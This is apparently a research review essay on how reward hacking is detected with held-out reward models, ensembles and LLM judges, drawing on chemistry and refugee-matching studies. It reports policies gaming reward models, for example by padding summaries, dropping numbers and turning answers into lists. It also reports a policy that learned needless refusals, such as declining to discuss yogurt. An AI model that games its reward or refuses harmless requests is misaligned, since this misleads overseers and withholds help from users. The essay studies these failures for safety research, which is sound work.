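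In *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025) designed EGFR inhibitors for activity, stability in the body and the ability to cross membranes. Their main evidence of reward hacking is the designs' distance from the training data. When they set no limit on that distance, the predicted properties improved, but the molecules became very unlike both the training data and known EGFR drugs. When they required a minimum similarity to each predictor's training data, many designs kept a chemical core typical of known inhibitors. Predictions are less reliable far from the training data, but distance alone doesn't show that these were wrong.

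Several recent checks resemble the model control. *Graph Forward Distribution Matching for Molecular Inverse Design* (2026) rescored its molecules with two other kinds of predictor trained on identical data, and its method still ranked first. *Controllable Molecular Generative Foundation Models* (2026) did much the same. These checks can show that a ranking doesn't depend on one type of predictor, but all the predictors may share errors from the training molecules.

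Other papers rescore designs with an unrelated model, which makes it more likely that the two models already disagreed. *Inference-Time Steering Across Scaffolds and Epitopes for Sample-Efficient De Novo Nanobody Design* (2026) describes a search for small antibodies that put 53% of its effort into one protein framework because a structure predictor scored it highly. None of the resulting designs passed a check by a different structure predictor. The paper describes this as a vulnerability to reward hacking. The two predictors may instead disagree about that framework in general, in which case unsteered designs with equally high scores should also fail the second predictor's check.

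In *Hit Expansion via Localized Exploration of Synthesizable Chemical Space* (2026), the rank correlation between the optimized score and a separate score was below 0.3. The paper attributes this to general disagreement between the two scoring methods, because the correlation was low for both optimizers' molecules. But the paper rescored only each optimizer's top 50 molecules, and correlations tend to be weak within such a narrow range of scores. Measuring how much the two methods disagreed before optimization would require scoring unoptimized molecules with both.

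### What carries over to reward models

Developers can use both of Renz and colleagues' controls with language models. They would also need to train another reward model on the same half of the comparisons with a different seed. If this model's gap is nearly as large as the held-out model's, most of the split-specific error comes from randomness in training, and averaging several training runs should reduce it without new data. If the gap is much smaller, the sample of comparisons matters more.

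Langevin and colleagues' main lesson also applies to language models. Researchers should measure how much the reward models disagree on ordinary outputs before interpreting a gap on optimized ones. This is easier with a language model because they can sample more responses from the reference policy, which is also where optimization starts, instead of inventing variants of 84 molecules. They can then use the matched-score averages described earlier instead of tolerance intervals.

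The size of the disagreement between forests trained on 18 active molecules is a poor guide to how much reward models disagree. Go and colleagues trained each of their reward models on 10,000 comparisons. Forest scores also can't exceed 1, whereas a reward model's score has no fixed upper limit.

*Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning* (2023) is a closer chemical parallel. It trained a model to score molecules from chemists' preferences, used that score to steer a network that writes molecules as text, like the one in the dispute, and judged the results by looking at examples. Training two such models on separate halves of the chemists' choices would test the split design on preference data, and chemists could judge the molecules on which the scores disagreed.

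## Does training the second model on separate data remove the bias?

Separate training data removes the bias that comes from noise in the first model, but not the bias that both models share. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) proves this for decisions such as which city a refugee should move to. An analyst fits a model to past outcomes, uses it to find a better assignment, and wants to know how much outcomes would improve. Past data don't show how people would have fared under a different assignment, so many analysts fill in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions, a method the paper calls model-based evaluation.

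### The bias that survives splitting

The most careful version uses four separate samples: one to fit the model that guides the policy, one to optimize the policy, one to fit a second model, and one to evaluate the policy with it. Write Q(x, t) for the true average outcome when person x gets treatment t, and Q̂(x, t) for the second model's prediction. On average,

model-based estimate = true value of the policy + average of [Q̂(x, t) − Q(x, t)] over the treatments the policy chooses

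If the second model's errors average out to zero for every combination of person and treatment, the last term disappears and splitting removes the bias. But if the fitting method tends to overpredict for certain combinations, and the policy favours those combinations, the estimate will be too high however the data are split.

For reward models, this leftover bias is ΔS, the shared error the policy has gained.

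Bastani and colleagues also show that models can share errors even when they pass the usual checks. Analysts defend model-based evaluation by arguing that their models are accurate, stable and well calibrated, that past assignments were random, that their type of model is flexible enough to represent the truth, or that they evaluated on separate data. Bastani and colleagues construct one example that meets every condition except flexibility, and another that meets them all.

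### A straight line fitted to a peak

Suppose the treatment is a dose between 0 and 1. The outcome rises in a straight line from 0 to a peak of height y_max at dose t₀, then falls in a straight line back to 0 at dose 1. The analyst has unlimited, noise-free data on evenly spread doses and fits a straight line through the origin. The best-fitting line has the slope

slope = (1 + t₀) × y_max / 2

With a peak of height 1 at dose 0.99, the slope is 0.995. The line's mean squared error is only 0.0033, and the line accounts for 96% of the variance in outcomes.

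The fitted line never turns down, so the best dose appears to be 1, with a predicted outcome of 0.995. The true outcome at that dose is 0. Compared with a random dose, which would give 0.5 on average, the analyst reports a gain of 0.495, but the true result is a loss of 0.5.

A second line fitted to separate data would be identical to the first, because each sample is unlimited. It would also predict 0.995, so the gap between the two models would be zero even though both have the same error.

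The line is badly wrong only for doses above 0.99, which make up 1% of the data and so barely affect its average accuracy. Bastani and colleagues concede that such a sudden collapse may be unlikely in practice. They needed it because their example has only one input, whereas a model with many inputs can be wrong in many more places.

### A correct model that is still optimistic

A more flexible model would solve that problem, so the other example uses a model that can represent the truth exactly. Refugees go to location A or location B, and almost all past refugees went to B. A single number x, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, describes each person. The outcome is b × x plus noise in both locations, so moving people between them changes nothing.

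The model has one coefficient for x and another for an extra effect of x in B. Since almost everyone in the data is in B, the data determine the sum of the two coefficients, b, much better than either one. The analyst uses ridge regression, which penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients. Two coefficients of b/2 have a smaller sum of squares than one of b and one of 0, so ridge regression divides b about equally between them. The predictions are then about right in B but only about half as large as they should be in A.

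If b = 1 and a person has x = −1, the model predicts −1 in B and −0.5 in A, although the true outcome is −1 in both. The policy therefore assigns everyone with a negative x to A and appears to help them. The average spurious gain is about b/(2√(2π)), or 0.20b. Bastani and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the gain estimated with a second ridge model trained on fresh data is also at least b/(3√(2π)), or 0.13b, minus a term that shrinks to zero as the dataset grows.

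The effect doesn't require extreme numbers. If 2% of past refugees went to A, b is 1 and the penalty is 0.2 times the sum of squared coefficients, then with plenty of data the coefficients are about 0.48 and 0.43. The spurious gain is 0.17, but the model's mean squared error is only 0.013 higher than the true model's. Every large sample gives almost the same coefficients, so splitting the data makes no difference.

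More data would eventually fix the problem if the share of refugees in A stayed the same and the analyst reduced the penalty. In the proof, that share shrinks as the dataset grows, so A remains poorly covered. This assumption is artificial for two cities but more natural for language models, which can produce many kinds of response that hardly appear in any set of comparisons.

### Spurious gains in refugee matching

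To see how large the bias could be in practice, Bastani and colleagues simulated the placement of refugees in the United States. Each person's chance of finding work was half a personal effect and half a location effect, with no interaction between them, and every location was filled to capacity. So different assignments could change who found work, but not the expected number who did.

They trained prediction models on 33,000 simulated refugees, then assigned groups of 1,000 new refugees to 43 locations and repeated the evaluation 250 times. The method Kirk Bansak's team used in 2018, based on gradient-boosted trees, produced estimated employment gains of around 60% when the true gain was zero. Published studies of real refugees had reported gains of 22% to 75%. Two other types of model had smaller biases, although other versions of the simulation reversed that order.

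Some analysts check such results by bootstrapping, or refitting the model on random resamples of its own training data. In the simulation, bootstrapping removed none of the bias with a penalized logistic regression. With boosted trees, the bias was smaller but still large. With random forests, most of the bias disappeared, but bootstrapped forests made sizable errors in both directions in other setups.

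All these figures come from evaluating a policy with the same model or with bootstrapped models. A bootstrapped model reuses most of the first model's data, so it repeats some errors specific to that data, which a model trained on separate data would not. The 60% figure therefore doesn't measure the bias left after a full split. The argument that fully separate data doesn't remove the bias rests on the bias formula and the two constructed examples. The logistic regression may come closest to an empirical test, since its bias came mostly from being too simple, and a logistic regression trained on fresh data would probably have the same problem. Training another model on 33,000 new simulated refugees would answer the question for this setting.

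Few analysts train the second model on separate data. Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* and found 55 papers that estimated a model, used it to optimize a decision and reported an improvement. Of these, 53 relied on model-based evaluation. Thirty-five papers used the same fitted model to optimize and evaluate the decision, and only four trained a separate evaluation model on held-out data. The most common defence was predictive accuracy, which 25 papers cited.

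### The reply from the refugee researchers

*Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) re-estimated the 2018 gains without relying on the model's predictions being right. One method, inverse probability weighting, uses only refugees who happened to go where the algorithm would have sent them. Two augmented versions start from the model's predictions and correct them with those refugees' actual outcomes. Under the historical assignment, 33.7% of the refugees found work.

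| Method | Estimated gain, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 13.2 | not given |
| Inverse probability weighting | 14.2 | −0.4 to 28.8 |
| Augmented | 9.6 | −4.5 to 23.6 |
| Augmented, with local probabilities | 10.8 | 1.1 to 20.6 |

They repeated the analysis with newer data, other models and other ways of grouping locations. Most intervals excluded zero, and the model-based estimate was sometimes higher and sometimes lower than the others. They conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the original results.

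The reply's evidence that the algorithm helps is stronger than its evidence that the model-based figure was accurate. All three intervals in the table include a gain of 5 points, and if that were the true gain, the model-based estimate would be more than two and a half times too high. The two papers are compatible because the simulation shows that the method can report a large gain where none exists, while the reply suggests that a real gain existed in this case.

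Bansak and colleagues also suggest why their models might not have been optimistic. Regularization, which includes techniques like the ridge penalty, may have pulled the highest predictions down towards the average and so made the models understate how much a good match helps. Regularization produced false gains in the ridge example, but it could also hide real ones. Shared error can therefore make a held-out score too low as well as too high.

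### Which assumptions hold for reward models

The argument applies to language models if the prompt is treated as the person, the response as the treatment and the held-out reward model as the second model. The bias formula still holds because it requires no assumption about what the treatments are.

Poor coverage also carries over to the second model, since crowdworkers mostly compare responses from earlier models, while an optimized policy may write quite different ones. Regularization carries over as well. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, for example, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained their reward models with a regularization term based on the squared scores. The straight-line example is a weaker analogy, since a large neural network can fit far more complicated patterns than a line.

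Preference labels are another source of shared error in reward models. Unlike a record of whether a refugee found a job, a preference label is someone's opinion, and more labels from the same people won't remove a bias they share.

The possible underestimation that Bansak and colleagues describe applies only partly here. If regularization shrinks the score differences between all responses by the same factor, dividing the scores by their standard deviation undoes the shrinkage. If it shrinks them mainly for unusual responses, the rescaled scores will still be wrong for those responses.

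Their model-free check works poorly here, because an optimized policy will almost never reproduce a long response that someone has already judged. But developers can show people any new response and ask them to judge it, whereas a resettlement agency can't observe how the same refugee would have fared in another city.

The size of the bias in reward models depends on how often separately trained reward models make the same mistakes, so it can't be estimated from the size of the bias in the refugee simulation.

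### Accuracy on held-out comparisons is weak protection

Developers might hope that a reward model that is accurate on held-out comparisons has little shared error. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) tested simulated robots that plan with such a model. The planner generates 256 action plans by adding noise to the behaviour of a policy trained to copy demonstrations. It scores each plan with the reward model and acts on a weighted average that favours high-scoring plans. In a "hard" search, nearly all the weight goes to the top few plans.

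A reward model trained on 500 comparisons for a task in which a robot arm opens a drawer ranked 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true quality of the planner's own proposals. When the planner searched hard, it failed to open the drawer in 9 of 20 runs, although the copied policy opened it every time. By contrast, the scores of a reward model for a hopping robot had a correlation with true reward of only 0.08 on the labelled data but 0.66 on the planner's proposals.

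The drawer result is surprising because, if learned scores and true rewards are jointly normal and the pairs are random draws from the same population, accuracy determines the correlation ρ between them:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

An accuracy of 88% would then imply a correlation of 0.93. The measured correlation was 0.07 because the held-out pairs and the planner's proposals came from different populations.

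A model trained on one author's comparisons of 300 pairs did even worse. It ranked 97% of held-out pairs correctly, but the drawer opened in none of the 20 hard-search runs. The author had marked 55 of the 300 pairs as too close to call. When Bakshi and Bose trained on all 300 pairs ordered by true reward, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, but it never did when they used only the clear pairs. Accuracy on clear pairs doesn't measure how well a model can choose between similar plans, which the planner has to do. Best-of-n also chooses among responses from one policy, many of which may be close in quality.

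Bakshi and Bose prove a bound on how far the predicted gain can be from the true one. For a planner that picks the top plan out of N, it is

|predicted gain − true gain| ≤ σ_e × √(N − 1)

where σ_e is the standard deviation of the scorer's errors across those N plans. With 256 plans, the difference can be up to 16 times σ_e in the worst case. Accuracy on other pairs doesn't appear in the bound.

The safest remedy tested was to check the scorer on 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals and search less hard when it ranked them badly. The check worked less well when the person ranking the proposals had also labelled the training data. The drawer then opened in 5 of 10 runs, compared with 10 of 10 when the other author ranked them. Adjusting for pairs marked as ties also raised this to 10 of 10, so shared opinions were not the only cause. Still, a held-out reward model has the same weakness,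 because its labels come from the same group of people.

### Accuracy and policy quality in language models

Studies of language models have tested whether a reward model's accuracy predicts how good the optimized policy will be. The bias of a held-out score is a separate question, but both depend on how the reward model behaves on responses the policy favours.

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on preference data with different shares of the labels reversed. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and optimized policies against the others. The rank correlation between reward model accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality.

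They also calculated how accuracy should relate to overoptimization if the reward models' only error were independent, normally distributed noise. Some of their reward models clearly departed from the predicted curve. With one choice of true reward, harder selection caused almost no decline in true reward, while with another, true reward fell noticeably for nearly every reward model. Accuracy alone could not distinguish these cases.

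Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, found weaker correlations than Wen and colleagues did. They trained four language models with reinforcement learning against each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as the true reward. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even when they measured both on the training prompts. One possible reason is that Wen and colleagues' reward models differed mainly in how noisy their labels were, whereas these 13 were more diverse.

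Shang and colleagues explain that a reward model's error has little effect on training if it falls on a response the policy almost never writes. An error can even help. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1, one that the policy writes more often has 0.8, and all others have −1. Training on the true reward at first makes the 0.8 response dominant and can stall there for a long time. If a reward model wrongly gives that response −1, the policy reaches the best response sooner. Because the effect of an error depends on which responses the policy writes, the same reward model can work well for one policy and badly for another.

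The choice of test pairs also matters a great deal. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 ways of testing reward models on mathematics problems and measured how well each predicted overoptimization under best-of-n. One test paired correct solutions written by people with wrong ones from a single version of GPT-4, and its results explained at most 3% of the variation in overoptimization between reward models. Another compared three correct and three wrong solutions from a variety of models and explained 84% to 94%. In the weaker test, the human solutions were much shorter than the model's, so a reward model could tell them apart without judging the mathematics.

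Accuracy can be useful when the test pairs resemble the choices that arise during optimization. In mathematics, the correct answer is also known, but the test labels for preference data usually come from the same source as the training labels, so reproducing the labellers' mistakes raises a reward model's accuracy.

### What splitting costs and what cross-fitting recovers

Splitting leaves each reward model with half the comparisons. Suppose halving the data doubles the variance of the split-specific error. In the earlier example, true reward had a variance of 1.0, and shared and split-specific error had variances of 0.5 each. If those figures describe a model trained on half the data, a model trained on all of it would have a split-specific variance of 0.25 and the same shared variance of 0.5. Best-of-16 would then gain 1.34 in true reward instead of 1.25, so splitting reduces the gain by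 about 7%.

A full split in Bastani and colleagues' sense also needs separate prompts for optimizing and evaluating the policy. Prompts are cheaper than comparisons because the reward models score the responses, so nobody has to label them.

Cross-fitting uses all the data in both roles. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016) defines it as swapping the roles of the two samples and averaging the results. For reward models, a developer would optimize one policy against model 1 and score it with model 2, then do the reverse with a second policy. The average of the two gaps is less noisy than either one. With best-of-n, the swap only requires rescoring the same responses, but with reinforcement learning it requires a second training run.

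Swapping the two models' roles recovers precision in the estimate but not the quality lost by splitting the data, because each policy still learns from a reward model trained on half of it. The swap also leaves the shared error in place, since ΔS is the same on average in both directions.

In the 2016 paper's simulated example, splitting completely removes the bias from overfitting, and cross-fitting also removes it while keeping about the same precision as using the full sample. But the method also depends on a formula in which small errors in the fitted model hardly affect the final estimate. Without such a formula, cross-fitting brought relatively little benefit in the simulations in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025). A plain average of held-out scores is not such a formula, so if the held-out model overrates the policy's responses by 0.3 points on average, the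 estimate is 0.3 points too high.

Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, study how to get an unbiased estimate when a judge with random noise scores each response K times. Their method selects a response using K − 1 of the scores, evaluates it with the remaining one, and repeats this until each score has served as the evaluation. With K = 3, for example, it first selects with scores 1 and 2 and evaluates with score 3, then rotates. The average is an unbiased estimate for a procedure that selects with K − 1 scores. They prove that no estimate from the same scores is always unbiased for selection with all K. Developers who split their comparisons and then retrain on all of them face a similar problem, because they measured the gap for the weaker reward models trained on the splits.

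Removing the bias can also make the estimate less accurate. For two equally good responses with normally distributed noise, Shah and Li's method has a mean squared error 1.7 times that of reporting the higher average score when K is 10, and 3.2 times when K is 100. The method also estimates only the judge's own average opinion, including any shared error.

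## How often do separately trained reward models make the same mistakes?

A split can't expose mistakes that both reward models make, so its usefulness depends on how much their mistakes overlap. No one has yet run the three-way experiment that would measure this overlap directly. The existing evidence, which comes from reward models that differ in other ways and from language models used as judges, suggests that the overlap is large.

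### Where shared error comes from

| Source of error | Does a disjoint split change it? | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| The particular comparisons in each half | Yes | |
| The random seed used in training | Yes, if the seeds differ | |
| The tastes and instructions of the people who judged | No | Labels from other people |
| The kinds of response they compared | No | Responses from other policies |
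| The pretrained language model underneath | No | Another base |
| Architecture and regularization | No | Another design |

As in the earlier examples, both reward models can make the same mistakes because labellers favour long answers, because the labellers did not compare some kinds of response, or because of regularization.

The pretrained base is a less obvious source of shared mistakes, since developers often treat it as a neutral starting point. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) scored every word fragment in a model's vocabulary as a reply to a prompt and compared the highest- and lowest-scoring replies. Reward models built on Llama, Meta's family of language models, differed systematically in their values from those built on Google's Gemma. The base models' word probabilities showed the same pattern before any preference training. The differences also appeared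 when the researchers trained their own reward models using the same source and amount of preference data. Two reward models built on Llama are therefore likely to share Llama's leanings, even if a developer carefully divides the preference comparisons between them.

### How much error comes with the base

Eisenstein and colleagues isolated the effect of the base model. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each task, they then trained every model five times on the same preference comparisons, using different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

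The reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary test pairs. At the largest size, their accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. They differed more clearly under best-of-n, when one reward model picked a response and the others scored it. The table shows how much the picked response gained over an unselected one according to the model that picked it, and how much smaller that gain was according to the other models, calculated from the published averages.

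| Task | Size of reward model | Gain on the model that picked | Gap, same pretraining | Gap, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, n = 64 | 220 million | 1.39 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| | 770 million | 2.12 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| | 3 billion | 2.21 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Dialogue, n = 32 | 220 million | 1.61 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| | 770 million | 1.56 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| | 3 billion | 1.71 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

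On the same responses, a scorer with the same pretraining detected between 27% and 59% of the gap that a scorer with different pretraining did. Best-of-n has no excess gap, so the measured gaps are entirely selection bias, and the two columns differ only in how much of the error each scorer could detect.

Eisenstein and colleagues argue that Bai and colleagues' split experiment may have understated reward hacking because both of its reward models were built on bases with the same pretraining data. The table supports this argument but doesn't show how large the understatement was. The table's same-pretraining scorers were trained on the same comparisons as the selecting model, as in Renz and colleagues' model control, so a scorer trained on fresh comparisons would have revealed somewhat more reward hacking. On the other hand, the five T5 models shared an architecture and a source of text,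 and bases from different companies may differ more than bases with different seeds.

As reinforcement learning progressed, the reward models' rankings of the policy's summaries agreed less and less, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Agreement was lowest between pairs of reward models with different pretraining.

### What averaging several reward models removes

If reward models make different mistakes, combining several into an ensemble should cancel some of the errors. Averaging J reward models, each trained on its own sample, divides the variance of the split-specific error by J but does not change the shared error.

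In the earlier example, true reward had a variance of 1.0 and each of the two kinds of error had a variance of 0.5. The results below are for best-of-16 with one reward model and with the average of five.

| | One reward model | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| True reward gained | 1.25 | 1.40 |
| Shared error gained | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Split-specific error gained | 0.62 | 0.14 |

The responses get better, and most of the visible gap disappears. But the policy also picks up more shared error than before, because selection acts more strongly on everything the five models agree about when the scores are less noisy. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the members of an ensemble share a bias, the optimized policy converges to the one that is best for the biased average.

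Coste, Anwar and colleagues reported encouraging results in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used Gao and colleagues' design, with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters supplying the labels, and trained five small reward models on identical data with different seeds. In half of their experiments they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. They tried three ways of combining the scores:

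- the plain average;
- the lowest of the five scores;
- the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the five.

Under best-of-n, with n up to 12,500, all three rules beat single reward models, improving the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The gold score never declined with the two cautious rules, but it did with the plain average when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the cautious rules needed a KL penalty to prevent overoptimization, but a weight of 0.01 was enough and didn't noticeably reduce performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which considerably limited the policy's improvement.

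The measurements of disagreement show how the cautious rules work. When PPO optimized the plain average with noisy labels, the variance among the five scores grew about 2.5 times during training. With the penalty for disagreement, it grew by only about 20%. Under the plain average, the policy drifted towards responses that some members overrated, and the penalty removed the advantage of producing them. Neither cautious rule can discourage a response that all five members overrate by the same amount.

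### The exploits that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles help. They compared single reward models with ensembles of five that either shared a base or had different bases, and used a larger reward model trained on the same preference data to judge the responses. For summaries at the largest size, the best-of-64 response beat an ordinary one 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with a shared-base ensemble and 90.0% with a different-base ensemble. For dialogue, the best-of-32 figures were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%.

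In reinforcement learning on the summary task, averaging five reward models with different bases reduced the drop in the larger model's score but did not prevent it. With the smallest reward models, weakening the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered that score from −0.46 to −1.78 for single reward models and from −0.34 to −0.82 for the average of five.

The team then looked at what the policies had learned to write, and identified five habits that optimization against the ensemble failed to prevent:

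- In dialogue, answers turned into lists. About 8% of the answers in the preference data had this format, whether people had preferred or rejected them. After training, roughly 50% did.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- Those summaries also copied passages from the post that were twice as long.
- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became very short.
- They also left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer specifics has fewer ways to be wrong.

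The proposed explanation is that disagreement within an ensemble is a good measure of uncertainty for borderline cases but a poor one far from the training data. If slightly longer summaries win slightly more often in the training data, the reward models may all extend that trend well past the longest summary anyone judged. Their scores then agree, which makes the ensemble look confident.

People did not judge whether these responses were worse. The team called the habits reward hacks because they went far beyond anything in the preference data. That is good evidence that leaving numbers out of news summaries was a hack, and weaker evidence that writing lists was. Only three of the five members, when used alone, produced policies that wrote lists about half the time, so the list habit varied in strength between members. Still, a held-out reward model from the same recipe would probably have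 rewarded most of these changes.

### Why the two papers sound so different

Coste and colleagues reported that ensembles can practically eliminate overoptimization, while Eisenstein and colleagues reported that they don't eliminate reward hacking. Much of the difference comes from what they used as the ground truth. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the gold model both wrote the labels and judged the results. The labels could contain random errors but had no systematic bias relative to the gold model, so the experiments left out the most persistent source of shared mistakes in the table above. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks.

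The papers also apply different tests. The first paper's test is whether the gold score falls as optimization continues. By that standard, the second paper's ensembles with different bases also did well, because at the two larger sizes the evaluating reward model's score never fell as the KL penalty weakened. The second paper's more pessimistic conclusion comes from reading the outputs and from using a different judge. When the team replaced the evaluating reward model with PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those comparisons, they found more reward hacking after reinforcement learning. They conclude that an evaluator trained on the same preference data can overstate a policy's performance.

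That comparison is directly relevant to the split design, but PaLM 2 differed from the reward models in its base model as well as its training data, and it may have applied different criteria. The two papers are compatible because ensembles remove errors that their members don't share, and those errors caused most of the harm in the setting that Coste and colleagues built.

### Failures across independently built reward models

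Reward models from different developers should share fewer mistakes. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models from five families on pairs containing a sound response and one written to exploit typical weaknesses. On average, the models scored the sound response higher in 68% to 84% of pairs. Every model was weak in at least one category, but the weak categories differed between models, so a second reward model would often correct the first one's mistakes.

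A held-out reward model wouldn't always detect an exploit of another reward model. In a category called hedge stripping, one Llama-based reward model scored the sound response higher in only 21% of pairs, and another did so in 40%. They failed on 79% and 60% of the pairs, so both must have failed on at least 39%, and on those pairs neither would have detected an exploit of the other.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) provides evidence that mistakes are less widely shared. Attacks designed to fool one leading reward model transferred weakly or not at all to others. But an attack aimed at a single model can succeed by exploiting quirks specific to that model, so this result doesn't rule out large shared weaknesses.

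### Language models used as judges

Many developers use a general language model to judge the responses instead of a second reward model. These judges weren't trained on the same comparisons, which removes one source of shared error, but their mistakes still coincide far more than chance would predict.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares hundreds of language models in pairs, measuring how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Some of this agreement must come from the questions, since certain wrong answers are tempting to people and models alike, but shared errors make a second model less useful for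 catching the first one's mistakes whatever their cause.

Using models from different companies reduced shared mistakes less than one might hope. On the first leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 2 percentage points more often than an otherwise similar pair. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often than an average pair. On the second leaderboard, company and architecture mattered more. Sharing a company added 7 points and sharing an architecture added 8, while the same increase in accuracy added 5.

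Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors are independent. Their measure therefore takes the agreement beyond what independent models of the same accuracy would show, and divides it by the most that could be left:

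similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Across 130 models, similarity rose with capability, even though the study compared only models from different developers. If the trend has continued, today's strongest judges share more blind spots than the ones in the study did.

They also showed that judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. Nine judges marked the free-form answers of 39 models as right or wrong. One judge, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions with known answers (51% against 41%). After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between a judge's marks and its similarity to the model being marked was between 0.35 and 0.65. The study can't show that similarity causes the higher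 marks.

A held-out scorer can thus be too closely related to the policy as well as to the training reward model. Subtracting the reference policy's score partly corrects for this, because the reference policy usually comes from the same family as the optimized one. Any constant bonus the scorer gives that family cancels, leaving only the effect of changes during training in how closely the policy resembles the scorer.

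### How many opinions a panel is worth

Correlation limits what a larger panel can add. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, the error of their average is as large as if there had been

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For nine judges, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the panel worth 2.18 judges. Even an unlimited number with that correlation would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, 51 in total, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

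Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, found that four scorers were worth about 1.5 independent ones. They also explain why such figures can be too low. Researchers measure a scorer's error by subtracting a reference score, usually a human rating or a stronger model's score. Any noise in the reference enters every scorer's measured error, so it looks like a mistake they all made. For example, if two scorers have unrelated errors with a variance of 1, and the reference has noise with a variance of 1, their measured errors will have a correlation of 0.5.

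Errors in the reference labels could affect several of the results above. Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. They found that, measured against hand labels, the errors of a typical pair of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65, some of which may reflect the labellers' own quirks. Likewise, some of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong may have had the wrong answer recorded.

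Afrin and Shihab propose using two yardsticks with independent errors. The researcher measures one judge's error against the first yardstick and the other judge's error against the second, then calculates the covariance between the two measured errors, so the yardsticks' noise doesn't bias the result. This worked in simulation, but two yardsticks with unrelated errors are hard to find with real models.

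Their tests on school mathematics problems also show that a panel can make scores much less inflated without making the selected answers much better. Compared with single scorers, a panel of five reduced the overstatement of the selected answer's quality by 0.107, on a scale where a correct answer counts as 1, but raised the share of selected answers that were correct by only 0.028. The second gain was small partly because the model writing the answers was weak, and 59% of the problems had no correct answer among the candidates.

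### A refusal that only the second model marked down

A second reward model from another source can expose errors that a data split would hide. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, for example, the training reward model was trained on the harmlessness part of Bai and colleagues' data, and the held-out model came from an unrelated project. The training model gave positive scores to refusals to discuss the health benefits of yogurt, while the held-out model gave them negative scores.

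The change of sign is weak evidence, because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. The response itself is conclusive, because refusing to discuss yogurt makes nobody safer. A reward model trained on the other half of the harmlessness data would probably have given the refusals high scores too, as with the therapy advice.

The problem affected every training method in the comparison. It did not arise on a second dataset, BeaverTails, whose prompts really are harmful, so refusing is the right answer. The paper therefore treats BeaverTails as the cleaner test. On both datasets, one method did far worse than the others under the held-out models, although it had trained well under the original ones. This method fine-tunes a policy to produce responses that match stated reward values, which ties it closely to the reward models that supplied those values. The same held-out models scored every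 method, so a general difference in standards between the two sets of reward models is a less likely explanation for this method's poor results.

### Choosing the second model

Write S′ for the second model's own systematic error, which equals S only if the two models follow the same recipe. The expected gap becomes

gap = Δe_T + ΔS − ΔS′

In the running example, a second model from the same recipe has ΔS′ = ΔS, and the gap is 0.62. If the second model's systematic error is unrelated to what the policy gained, ΔS′ is zero and the gap is 1.25, the full overstatement. If the second model underrates the selected responses by 0.5, the gap is 1.75, and 0.5 of that comes from the second model's error, not the training reward model's.

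That last case need not involve a mistake. Suppose the first dataset's labellers liked short answers and the second's liked detail. A policy that learns to be brief will score higher on the first reward model and lower on the second, though it has done what the first group asked for. Such disagreements can be severe. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out scorers from different model families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, responses that one scorer ranked highly tended to rank low with the other, so the choice of scorer could decide whether a policy appeared to be hacking.

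| Second model | Errors it can expose | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Same comparisons, new seed | Randomness in training | Almost everything else stays hidden |
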